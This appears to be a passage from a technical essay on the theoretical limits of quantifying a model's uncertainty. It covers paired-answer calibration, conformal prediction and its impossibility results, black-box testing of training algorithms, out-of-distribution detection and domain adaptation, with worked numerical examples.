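Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) showed that the loss functions in use do not reward honest reports. One common type averages an ordinary penalty over the reported distribution. With the quadratic score, this average equals the penalty for the mean forecast plus the variance of the distribution. For the factory coin, an honest report spreads probability evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12. Its penalty on every toss is therefore 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, compared with only 1/4 for pretending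 to be certain that the coin is fair.

Seeing more tosses does not correct this. If the factory coin lands heads twice in three tosses, the loss is lowest for a system that reports complete certainty that the bias is exactly two thirds. The same report would have the lowest loss after two million heads in three million tosses. Some developers add a penalty for reports that are far from an even spread, but then the uncertainty the system reports depends partly on how strong they make the penalty.

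Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) then concluded that no loss seems to reward honest second-order reports the way proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities. A short argument supports this conclusion. The loss compares the report with a single toss, which is equally likely to be heads or tails for both coins. Any given report therefore has the same expected loss for both coins, so a report that is best for one is also best for the other. No loss can make "certainly fair" the only best report for the fair coin and "every bias is equally likely" the only best report for the factory coin. This is an indistinguishability argument, like the one about Maria Keller's birthday.

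The formal theorem in the January 2023 version goes slightly further, stating that under certain conditions no loss can make an honest report even tie for best. This is too strong, because the quadratic score of the mean forecast meets the conditions, and under it an honest report always ties for best. But it ties with every other report that has the same mean, so the score gives the system no incentive to be honest about its epistemic uncertainty.

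### Tossing each coin twice

A second toss of the same coin removes the obstacle. Two tosses of a fair coin agree with probability 1/2. Two tosses of a factory coin that lands heads with probability *b* agree with probability *b*² + (1 − *b*)², which averages 2/3 over all values of *b* from 0 to 1. One pair of tosses is weak evidence, but if 1,000 coins are each tossed twice, about 500 pairs will agree if the coins are fair and about 667 if they come from the factory.

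In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a training method. They collect two independent answers to each question and train a model to predict both, showing it the first answer before it predicts the second. If the model's probabilities for the answers are already correct, seeing the first doesn't improve its prediction of the second. The more the first answer changes that prediction, the more the model still had to learn about the question.

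Suppose a model first gives an answer probability *p*, then *p′* after seeing that somebody else gave the same answer. The variance representing its epistemic uncertainty is *p*(*p′* − *p*). For heads on the fair coin, both probabilities are 1/2, so the variance is zero. For the factory coin, *p* is 1/2 and *p′* is 2/3, which gives 1/12, the variance of the even spread.

Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on pairs of answers if and only if it is second-order calibrated. A model is second-order calibrated when its probabilities and variances match the average and spread of the true probabilities among questions that it treats alike. Bengs and colleagues had argued that data for learning epistemic uncertainty cannot exist even in principle, because each question has only one true probability. Second-order calibration avoids this problem by measuring the spread over a group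 of questions. For example, ten thousand coins that look the same to the model can have a spread of biases, even though each coin has only one.

For a calibrated model, a small variance guarantees that the true probability is usually close to the stated one. If the variance is 0.0005, the two are within 10 percentage points of each other for at least 95 percent of such questions. For the factory coins, the variance is so large that the guarantee allows any bias.

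When a question has many possible answers, a model may give an answer a low probability because many answers are acceptable or because it does not know the right one. The ratio *p*/*p′* separates the two cases. Suppose a model gives "3 March" a probability of 1 in 365 both when asked to name any date and when asked for Maria Keller's birthday. Seeing one person name 3 March as an arbitrary date does not help predict what the next person will choose, so *p′* stays at 1 in 365 and the ratio is 1. But two people who know her birthday will give the same date, so *p′* rises to nearly 1 and the ratio falls to about 1 in 365.

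The chance that the people who supplied the training answers would never have given the model's answer is at most one minus this ratio. A model that is calibrated on pairs can therefore keep the rate of such answers below 5 percent by abstaining whenever the ratio is under 0.95.

Johnson and colleagues tested this on a small language model that they trained to make true statements about the digits of π. The model had seen early digits more often than later ones. For the 2,506th digit, which it had not learned, the ratio was 0.53 for the statement that the digit is even and 0.09 for the statement that its name is spelled S-E-V-E-N. The model's rate of false statements about the first 3,000 digits was generally slightly below the bound. A few ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and some of these were enormous, mostly for garbled answers.

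They also trained models on images with labels from more than 50 people each, to predict what fraction of people would choose each label. The better of their two models predicted an average squared error of 0.054, and its true error was 0.052. A common alternative trains several networks and takes their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Eight such networks predicted an error of 0.014, but their true error was 0.053. On a harder version of the task, their true error rose to 0.148, but their prediction stayed at 0.014. The paired method predicted 0.153 on that version, and its true error was 0.150.

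### More than two answers

Two tosses per coin reveal only the average and variance of the biases. Suppose half of another factory's coins land heads 79 percent of the time and the other half 21 percent. Their biases have almost the same variance as an even spread, so pairs of tosses agree about two thirds of the time for both factories. Four tosses per coin would distinguish the factories, but the difference is small. All four agree 40 percent of the time with an even spread and about 39 percent with the two kinds of coin.

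*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to any number *k* of answers per question. Its example is a set of X-rays for which a model gives a 50 percent chance that the patient needs a cast. The scans might all be ambiguous, or half might clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it is not, with the model unable to tell them apart. One doctor's opinion on each scan looks the same in both cases. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans but never on the clear ones.

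With *k* answers per question, a model can learn *k* features of the distribution of true probabilities, starting with its average and variance. As *k* grows, the model's reports can approach the full distribution, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*. This guarantee holds for any data distribution, but only on average over all questions that receive the same report. The number of examples that one method needs grows with the number of possible labels raised to the power *k*, though two answers per question are enough for some common measures of uncertainty.

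### Where a second answer comes from

A developer can easily get repeated answers when people supply the labels, by showing the same image or question to several of them. This is also easy when a small model learns to imitate a large one, because the developer can query the large model as often as necessary.

The answers have to be independent. If the second doctor sees the first one's opinion and copies it, the two will agree even on ambiguous scans, and the method will wrongly count that ambiguity as the model's ignorance. But independent answers can still be wrong. If most doctors misread a certain kind of fracture in the same way, a model can learn to predict their opinions perfectly and report no epistemic uncertainty. Similarly, a small model trained in this way learns to estimate how well it can predict the large model's answers, including the wrong ones.

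Some outcomes can't be observed twice under the same conditions. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a patient's health after treatment. A hospital can use the outcomes of similar patients as repeated observations, but this assumes that those patients all have the same chance of recovery. With only one outcome per patient, the records cannot show whether a predicted 50 percent chance applies to every patient or is the average of some who were sure to recover and others who were not.

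## Can testing show how reliable a model is on a particular input?

Ordinary tests of AI models, in which someone marks each answer right or wrong, have the same weakness as records with one outcome per patient, but they can show how good the answers are on average.

### What a spotless test record establishes

Suppose a model answers 1,000 fresh questions without an error. If its true error rate were 0.3 percent, the chance of such a run would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent. The tester can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3 percent. After *n* cases without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the use of this "rule of three" in emergency medicine, where a complication that nobody has seen yet may still be a real risk.

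*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the general formula. To show with confidence 1 − α that an error rate is below ε, a tester needs at least log α / log(1 − ε) answers in a row without an error. At 95 percent confidence, that means 299 answers for an error rate of 1 percent, 2,995 for 0.1 percent and about three million for one in a million. Marking three million answers at one a minute would take about 25 working years. A single error among 1,000 answers raises the upper limit on the error rate from 0.3 to about 0.47 percent.

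This is a certificate in the statistical sense, and the tester doesn't need to know how the model works. But the questions must be drawn independently from the same source as the later ones, and the developer must not have used them to improve the model. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to turn plain English into a formal engineering notation. The system succeeded in all 604 test cases, which puts its failure rate below about 0.5 percent. The paper rightly limits this claim to the mixture of prompts and models in the test. If several of the cases share a prompt, the 604 cases are weaker evidence than 604 separate prompts would be.

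The limit applies to the average over all questions. Suppose one question in a thousand is about tide tables, and the model gets all of these wrong and the rest right. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the 1,000 test questions is about tide tables. The tester's claim would still be true, since the overall error rate is only 0.1 percent, but a sailor who relied on it when asking about tide tables would get a wrong answer every time.

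### Conformal prediction

A tester can also use held-out data to attach a margin of error to each prediction. The most popular method is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed in the 1990s. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain a simple version with the example of a doctor who wants to tell patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. With 99 held-out patients and a target of 90 percent, it works as follows:

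1. Train any model on other patients.
2. Use it to predict the outcome for each of the 99 held-out patients, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 6 units.
4. For a new patient, give the model's prediction plus or minus 6.

If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, the error for that patient is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains, or "covers", the true outcome. This holds for any data distribution and any model, although a bad model will produce very wide intervals. For a multiple-choice question, the method produces a set of options instead of an interval.

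The 90 percent is an average over possible sets of held-out patients as well as over new patients, so an unlucky set gives a margin that is too narrow. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows how to allow for this. With 1,000 held-out patients, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the intervals cover at least 86 percent of future outcomes.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, prove that any method that guarantees average coverage for all data whose order carries no information is a form of conformal prediction, so no method outside conformal prediction can offer this guarantee or a stronger one.

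### An average can hide a group

Coverage can be 90 percent overall when it is 100 percent for nine tenths of the patients and 0 percent for the rest. Barber and colleagues describe a doctor whose statements are always wrong for patients under 25, but whose better results for older patients make up for this in the average. In Vovk's example, an overall error rate of 5 percent combines 10 percent for men with 0 percent for women, and neither group has reason to be happy with the overall figure.

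Average coverage limits how many patients can have low coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows that if average coverage is 90 percent, at least half of all patients have coverage of 80 percent or more, since otherwise the average miss rate would exceed 10 percent. Similarly, at least four fifths have coverage of 50 percent or more. If the guarantee has to hold for nine tenths of patients, however, the coverage it guarantees falls to zero, as in the case where a tenth of them have no coverage.

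### Why no method covers every input

The doctor would prefer intervals that cover the outcome with 90 percent probability for each patient, given that patient's age, symptoms and history. Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution of the data. If no exact combination of features has a positive probability, a method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length at practically every input. When the outcome is one of a fixed list of labels, the method must include each label in its predicted set at least 90 percent of the time.

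The proof is an indistinguishability argument. Take one patient, Ben, whose exact features have no chance of appearing in the data. Now imagine a second world that differs from the first only in that patients exactly like Ben always have the outcome *y*. The data look the same in both worlds, so the method gives Ben the same set with the same probabilities. In the second world the set must contain *y* at least 90 percent of the time, so it must do so in the first world too. This holds for every possible *y*. If *y* can be any number, a set that contains each number 90 percent of the time has infinite length on average. (The theorem still holds if the guarantee may fail for isolated inputs. The second world then changes the outcomes for a tiny group of patients around Ben.)

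Tibshirani and colleagues compare such a method to one that ignores the data, returning every possible outcome 90 percent of the time and the empty set otherwise. The second method satisfies the guarantee for everyone but is useless. A clear, simple pattern in the data doesn't help, because the guarantee must hold even if Ben is an exception to the pattern.

For a language model, the outcome of interest is often whether its answer is right. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied intervals for the probability of such a yes-or-no outcome. Barber asked for less than Vovk did, requiring only that the intervals contain the true probability for 90 percent of inputs on average. Suppose a model chooses its words partly at random and has a 70 percent chance of being right on every question. Even a million marked answers would look the same if the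 model were instead always right on 70 percent of questions and always wrong on the others, as long as no question occurs twice. The true probability for each question would then be either 0 or 100 percent, and the intervals would have to include the correct value even though the test results can't show which it is. By Barber's theorem, the intervals must therefore be at least 83 percentage points wide on average, however large the test is. For a model with a 99 percent chance of being right on every question, the minimum is only 5 points, because the intervals can miss the few questions that might always fail and still meet the 90 percent requirement.

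### Inputs that occur more than once

Neither proof works if inputs repeat. If many patients have exactly Ben's features, a tester can apply conformal prediction to those patients alone. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that, with a finite list of possible inputs, intervals for the average outcome at each input shrink toward zero width as the data grow.

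Text is made of a finite set of tokens, so this exception technically covers language models, but whether it helps depends on how often the same prompt recurs. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, found that if *M* inputs account for most of the probability and the sample size is *n*, narrow intervals are possible when *M* is much smaller than *n*² and impossible when it is much larger. Inputs start to repeat in the sample when *M* is about *n*², for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 will probably share a birthday. Repeated inputs show how much of the variation is chance, so the tester can estimate how far off the model's probabilities are on average. The guarantee is again an average over inputs, which is why it can extend to inputs that never appeared in the data.

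With a million marked answers, *n*² is 10¹². A parcel company's chatbot that mostly receives the same few thousand questions is well within this limit. A general assistant exceeds the limit if there are anything like 10¹⁰⁰⁴ meaningful texts of 1,000 tokens and its traffic isn't concentrated on a small fraction of them.

### Settling for less than every input

Barber and colleagues tried requiring 95 percent coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients, a compromise that would satisfy many doctors. A trivial way to achieve this is to make the intervals wide enough to miss only 0.5 percent of all outcomes. They then cannot miss more than 5 percent in any such group, even if all the misses fall within it. These intervals are usually far too wide to be useful, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. This is because the requirement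 covers every possible group, including one made up of exactly the patients for whom the predictions fail.

The problem becomes manageable if the tester names the groups in advance. Vovk's version of conformal prediction sorts the held-out examples into categories, such as men and women, and computes a separate margin for each. At 95 percent coverage, a category with fewer than 19 examples gets an infinite margin. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues give each patient the widest margin of any group the patient belongs to. This works well if the collection of groups is simple compared with the amount of data. They measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide up in every possible way. If the groups are all the spheres in a space of *d* features, the VC dimension is *d* + 1. When the VC dimension reaches about twice the number of examples,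 a slightly stronger form of the guarantee again becomes no better than the trivial solution.

Another approach is to assume that similar inputs have similar outcomes. If the relationship is a straight line and the errors follow a normal distribution, the textbook interval has exact coverage at every input. Weaker assumptions of smoothness allow coverage at each input to approach the target as the data grow, but this can happen very slowly. By a standard formula that Lee and Barber quote, halving the width of an interval for the average outcome takes about 4,000 times as much data if there are ten features and the outcome changes at a limited rate. The tester also has to know how smooth the relationship is, and cannot reliably estimate this from the data. For a language model, the assumption that similar inputs have similar outcomes is doubtful in places, because changing one word can turn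 an easy question into a hard one.

Attempts to measure coverage for individual inputs also depend on neighbours. Colombo estimated it for four data sets by checking how often the intervals covered the outcomes of the most similar examples, and found a variance of roughly 0.01 around a target of 95 percent. The number of neighbours was the logarithm of the sample size, which is six for 1,000 examples. With six neighbours, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.008 even if coverage were the same for every input, so much of the measured variance may be noise.

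Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, propose a guarantee between average coverage and coverage for each individual case. They limit the average of the miss rate's *k*th power to 0.1ᵏ, rather than limiting the average miss rate itself to 10 percent. With *k* = 1 this is ordinary average coverage, and as *k* grows it approaches a guarantee for every case. Ordinary coverage allows a miss rate of 20 percent or more in at most half of cases. That limit falls to a quarter with *k* = 2 and an eighth with *k* = 3. With *k* = 2, the miss rate can reach 100 percent in at most 1 percent of cases.

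These "cases" are neighbourhoods, not single inputs. The method draws neighbourhoods at random and looks for pairs of held-out examples that fall inside the same one. The chance that the intervals miss both outcomes in such a pair is the square of the local miss rate, so pairs give information about that rate that single examples can't. The method needs a lot of data. If each neighbourhood contains a tenth of the inputs, only about one pair in a hundred falls inside, and at the 10 percent level the formula gives infinite intervals until at least 100 pairs do, which takes about 20,000 held-out examples. The guarantee needs no assumption about smoothness, but it can hold even if the model fails completely on a group that is small compared with the neighbourhoods.

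### Testing a model and testing how it was made

So far the model has stayed fixed. In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, Luo and Barber (2024) point out that people often confuse how well a particular trained model performs with how well the training algorithm performs, meaning the average error of the models it produces from training sets of a given size. Held-out data can easily be used to evaluate the model, but Luo and Barber prove that they provide very little information about the algorithm.

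The theorem concerns black-box tests, which can run the training algorithm any number of times on real or invented data and examine the resulting models, but cannot analyse the algorithm's code. Suppose a tester wants to show that an algorithm does better than guessing on a yes-or-no task, with at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving one that does not. The tester has enough data for one training set and one extra example. Even if the algorithm always produces perfect models, no black-box test can approve it more than about 10 percent of the time.

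The reason is that a second algorithm could behave identically to a perfect one on everything the tester sees. This second algorithm produces a model that is always wrong if the training set contains any of certain rare examples, which are just common enough to appear in half of all training sets. It is no better than guessing, so a valid test approves it at most 5 percent of the time. But half the time the tester's data contain none of these ruinous examples, and the algorithm looks perfect. A test that approved perfect algorithms more than 10 percent of the time would therefore approve this one more than 5 percent of the time. Inventing data doesn't help, because there are infinitely many possible examples and the tester doesn't know which ones are ruinous.

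More data helps, but each complete training set counts as little more than one observation of the training algorithm. A simple test splits the data into separate batches, trains a model on each and asks each model one question. Luo and Barber show that this method is close to the best possible, although it seems wasteful. To show that an algorithm's error rate is below 5 percent, the tester needs 59 batches without an error, whereas showing the same for one trained model takes only 59 correct answers from that model. A company that trains a language model on most of the text it can find has enough data for only one batch.

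An algorithm is stable if removing one training example hardly changes the resulting model. Luo and Barber found that assuming stability solves the problem only if the algorithm is so stable that all its models perform almost equally well, in which case testing one of them is enough. With any weaker assumption of stability, the limit is the same as before.

Stability is also hard to confirm by experiment. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2022) proved a similar limit for tests of stability when the data can take infinitely many values. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extended it to finite data and limited computing power. Suppose a tester wants to show that removing an example noticeably changes a prediction at most 5 percent of the time. Even if the algorithm is perfectly stable, a test that is sure to succeed needs enough computing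 power for about 59 full training runs. It also needs a similar multiple of the data, unless there are so few possible examples that the tester can try them all. These limits do not apply to mathematical analysis of the algorithm. Statisticians have proved that some simple methods are stable, including predicting from the nearest neighbours, but modern training procedures are usually too complicated for such a proof.

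### After retraining

Suppose a developer's model answers 1,000 test questions without an error. The developer then retrains it with another month of data and still advertises an error rate below 0.3 percent. The test supported that figure only for the old model. To apply the figure to the new model, the developer needs a claim about the training algorithm, and the old test provides roughly one observation for that claim. Good results from ten earlier versions would be somewhat better evidence, but would amount to fewer than ten independent observations if the versions shared most of their training data. Conformal margins also become outdated after retraining, because they are calculated from the old model's errors.

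The developer can test the new model, which needs another 1,000 marked answers but not another 1,000 training sets. The questions should also be new if the developer used the old results to decide what to change.

Comparing the new model's answers with the old model's can also bound the new error rate without any marking. Wherever the new model is wrong, either the old model was wrong too or the two gave different answers. If the old error rate is below 0.3 percent and the models disagree on 1 percent of questions from the same source, the new error rate is below 1.3 percent, apart from sampling error in the measured disagreement. If they disagree on 20 percent, the bound is too loose to be useful, and somebody has to mark the new answers.

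## Can a model recognise inputs unlike its training data?

Test results apply only to inputs from the same source as the test questions. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs from any other source. If a model could do this, it could abstain on those inputs, and the test results would still apply to the rest.

### What a detector would have to learn

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines the task for a system trained on labelled examples of some known classes, such as photos of cats and dogs. After training, the system receives a mixture of familiar inputs from the same source as its training data and unfamiliar inputs that belong to none of the known classes, such as photos of aeroplanes. It has to label the familiar inputs correctly and flag the unfamiliar ones. It sees no unfamiliar inputs during training,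 and nobody knows in advance how common they will be.

Whether a system can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs depends on which models the training method can choose from and which pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions might occur. Fang and colleagues call detection "learnable" if a single training method, given enough data, can bring the average error as close as anyone likes to that of the best available model for every possible pair. The amount of data needed to get that close must be the same for every pair.

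A developer can limit false alarms without any unfamiliar data by setting the detector's threshold so that it flags only 5 percent of held-out familiar inputs. But *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that balancing false alarms against missed detections requires examples of unfamiliar inputs.

### Inputs that could be either

Suppose blurry photos make up 20 percent of familiar inputs and 50 percent of unfamiliar ones. A detector can always tell whether a sharp photo is familiar, but it has to treat all blurry photos alike. If 1 percent of inputs are unfamiliar, accepting blurry photos as familiar causes errors on 0.5 percent of all inputs, while flagging them as unfamiliar causes errors on 19.8 percent. If 90 percent of inputs are unfamiliar, accepting blurry photos causes errors on 45 percent and flagging them on only 2 percent. The detector should therefore accept blurry photos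 in the first case and flag them in the second. But the training data are the same in both cases, so no training method can make the right choice in both.

Fang and colleagues express this as a "linear condition" that must hold wherever detection is learnable. One available model may have the lowest error on familiar inputs, and another the lowest error on unfamiliar inputs. For every possible mixture of the two kinds, the lowest error of a single model must equal the average of those two errors, weighted by the shares of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A single model must therefore do as well on both kinds as the two specialists would. The condition fails for blurry photos. A specialist that accepts everything can be perfect on familiar inputs, and one that flags everything is perfect on unfamiliar inputs, but no single model is perfect on a mixture.

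The first impossibility theorem follows from this. If any pair of distributions may occur, detection is not learnable unless all the available models flag exactly the same inputs, in which case there is nothing to learn.

The second theorem covers cases where familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Detection is still not learnable if the available models have a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many inputs they can divide up in every possible way. The theorem also assumes that each input is flagged by at least one model and that there is no limit on how many inputs a model may accept. Neural networks of a fixed size normally have a finite VC dimension. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension makes success possible because it stops the models from fitting every chance pattern in the data.

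Fang and colleagues had conjectured that a finite VC dimension would be enough if one of the available models were always perfect. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproved this using models that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. Suppose the familiar inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the unfamiliar input is always the same secret number. The chance of drawing the secret number at random is zero, so the training data contain no clue to it. A detector that flags 5 percent of the range raises false alarms on 5 percent of familiar inputs and has only a 5 percent chance of catching a randomly chosen secret number. Garov and Chaudhuri also showed that allowing every conceivable model does not help if the only assumption is that the two kinds of input do not overlap.

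### Assumptions that make detection possible

If the number of possible inputs is finite and familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, a detector can flag everything that was not in the training data. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rare once the training data include nearly all the inputs likely to occur. Fang and colleagues prove that for large enough standard neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Language models technically meet this condition, but a detector that flagged every message it had not seen before would flag most messages.

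Another positive result assumes that the familiar inputs come from one of finitely many known distributions, so a system with enough training data can identify which one. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each familiar distribution, a single model is close to the best possible both on the familiar inputs and on every kind of unfamiliar input that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because researchers have only finitely many data sets, but someone must still limit the possible unfamiliar inputs so that such a model exists.

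Detection also becomes possible if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from every familiar one. The detector can then accept inputs within that distance of a training example and reject the rest, so it will never accept an unfamiliar input. The number of examples it needs depends on how widely the familiar inputs are scattered. If they all lie in a region of known size, the developer can fix the number in advance, as Fang and colleagues' definition requires. Otherwise, the developer can keep collecting examples until nearly all new ones fall close to earlier ones.

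Garov and Chaudhuri call this second kind of success non-uniform learnability. No single upper limit holds for every distribution, but the process always ends. Several otherwise impossible cases become possible under this definition. Instead of requiring a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, we can assume that the two kinds don't overlap and that the density of each changes at a limited rate, which prevents them from crowding together at the boundary. It can also be enough that the familiar inputs fill a region without holes or dents, so that anything between familiar inputs is also familiar.

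All these results require a suitable way to measure distance, which is hard to find for text because a single word can matter so much.

### A high probability does not make an input familiar

A detector can estimate how probable each input is and flag the improbable ones, but this can miss inputs unlike the training data. For example, if a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet a typical sequence contains about 100 tails. A detector that flags only improbable sequences would accept 1,000 heads. A typicality test instead flags any sequence whose probability is unusually high or unusually low.

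*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that image models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, assigned higher probabilities to photos of house numbers than to the kind of photos they had trained on. The models' estimates may have been inaccurate, but *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) showed that even perfect estimates would not solve the problem.

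For continuous measurements, models estimate a probability density, which is the probability per unit of the measurement. Suppose a factory makes cubes whose face areas are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every cube has the same probability density when measured by face area, but small cubes have the lowest density when measured by edge length, and large cubes have the lowest when measured by volume. A detector that flags low densities would therefore flag small cubes, large cubes or none at all, depending on which measurement it was given, even though all three measurements contain the same information.

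Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any ranking of the inputs, a reversible change in how the inputs are measured can give them densities in exactly that order. With two or more measurements, such a change can even swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution. Typicality tests have the same weakness.

In one example, nearly all the pixels in an image are almost black and about one in a thousand is white. The white pixels have the same density as the black ones because their colours span a range a thousand times smaller. The detector instead flags a few dark grey pixels that a person would hardly notice.

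Dividing the density of familiar inputs by that of unfamiliar ones removes the dependence on units, because changing how inputs are measured affects both densities equally. But calculating this ratio requires a guess about what the unfamiliar inputs will be like. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the density of familiar inputs is not enough on its own. When they deliberately made a density model of familiar images less accurate, it became steadily better at detecting unfamiliar ones.

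Language models assign probabilities to texts rather than densities, so the proof does not apply to them directly. Le Lan and Dinh note that arbitrary choices still matter, such as how a system divides text into tokens and which language it uses.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not identify a model's competence limit. A model may correctly add two long numbers that nobody has ever written down, yet repeat a popular misconception when answering a question that appears thousands of times in its training data.

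A model that can only answer "cat" or "dog" will always be wrong about an aeroplane. Other unfamiliar inputs still have a correct answer that the model can give, such as slightly different images from a hospital's new scanner. Li and colleagues point out that developers usually want the model to handle such changes rather than flag them, and that the two aims can conflict. They trained an image model to be uncertain about a varied set of unfamiliar pictures. This improved detection of unfamiliar inputs on most of their tests, but lowered the model's accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images by more than 10 percent.

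### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer might ask how accurate a model is on average in a new setting, rather than judge single inputs. There is often plenty of unlabelled data from the new setting, but labelling it is expensive. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without assumptions about the model, its accuracy can be estimated from unlabelled data only if the available data and the assumptions about what has changed determine how likely each label is for each input in the new setting. Anyone who knew these probabilities could also work out the best possible predictions, so estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary model is as hard as finding the best one.

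Suppose a simple model predicts that a patient has flu if the patient has a fever, and no flu otherwise. At the clinic that supplied the training data, it is right for 800 of 1,000 patients. At a second clinic, 840 of 1,000 patients have a fever, compared with 600 at the first, but nobody has tested them for flu. There are two simple explanations:

- The second clinic gives priority to people with a fever. Flu is as common as before among patients with a fever, and also among those without one. This is called covariate shift.
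- There is a flu outbreak. More patients have flu, but fever is as common as before among people with flu, and also among people without it. This is called label shift.

| | Fever and flu | Fever, no flu | Flu, no fever | Neither | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clinic | 450 | 150 | 50 | 350 | 80% |
| Second clinic, priority for fever | 630 | 210 | 20 | 140 | 77% |
| Second clinic, flu outbreak | 810 | 30 | 90 | 70 | 88% |

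The labelled data from the first clinic and the unlabelled data from the second are the same under both explanations, so any method must give the same estimate for both. That estimate will be off by at least 5.5 percentage points under one of them. Without an assumption about the change, the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Testing a few dozen patients with a fever would probably show which explanation is right, since 75 percent of such patients have flu under the first explanation and 96 percent under the second.

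Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar inputs above it equals the model's known accuracy on those inputs. The share of new inputs above the same threshold is then the estimate of the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They acknowledge that the method must still fail for some kinds of change in the data.

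A similar ambiguity affects detectors that continually adjust to incoming data. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows that unlabelled data is not always enough to distinguish a gradual change in the familiar inputs from a growing share of unfamiliar ones. A detector that mistakes unfamiliar inputs for changed familiar ones will learn to accept inputs it should flag.

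### Adapting to a new source

The developer could also try to train a model for the new setting, using labelled data from the old one and unlabelled data from the new one. This is called domain adaptation. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might make it work:

- The correct label for each input is the same in both settings.
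- The two sets of unlabelled inputs look similar to the models under consideration.
- At least one of these models does well in both settings.

The second and third assumptions together are enough. The error in the new setting is at most the error in the old one, plus a term for how different the inputs look and a term for the error of the best single model for both settings. Ben-David and colleagues proved that the first assumption cannot replace either of the others.

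A model can fail on new inputs even when they look similar to its training data, as an example with a row of closely spaced points shows. The training data contain only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the new setting contains only the even-numbered ones. The available models are cut-offs, which label everything to the left of some point 1 and the rest 0. Any stretch of the row contains almost the same share of the points in both settings, so these models can barely distinguish the two sets of inputs. No point occurs in both settings, so the labels cannot conflict. But the even-numbered points could all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1, and the available data would be the same. Whatever a method predicts, its error rates in these two cases add up to 100 percent, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

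A popular technique gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues describe two situations that no method could distinguish using the data. The technique reduces the error from 100 percent to almost zero in one situation and raises it by about as much in the other.

The third assumption is also hard to check, because finding out whether a model does well in the new setting requires labels from that setting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that making the two sets of inputs look alike cannot create labels where the old data have none.

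Even under stronger assumptions, a learner may need an impractical amount of data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner assume that each input has the same label in both settings and that the learner knows a very simple class of models, one of which is perfect in the new setting. The number of examples needed can still grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. A formula in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) implies that, with a trillion possible inputs, a method needs at least about 775,000 examples to guarantee a 90 percent chance that its error is at most 10 percent. This holds even if every input is at least half as likely in the old setting as in the new one.

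Ben-David also describes a helpful assumption, that inputs with different labels rarely lie close together. If it holds, a learner can reasonably give each new input the label of the nearest training example. Other approaches, PQ learning and testable learning, let the learner abstain on some inputs or reject the new data altogether.

### How well recent detectors work

Many detectors flag inputs on which the model has low confidence. This assumes that models have lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested the assumption with 14 models trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, confidence-based detectors also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average. The detectors often flagged familiar photos that showed several objects, because the model had low confidence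 in any single label.

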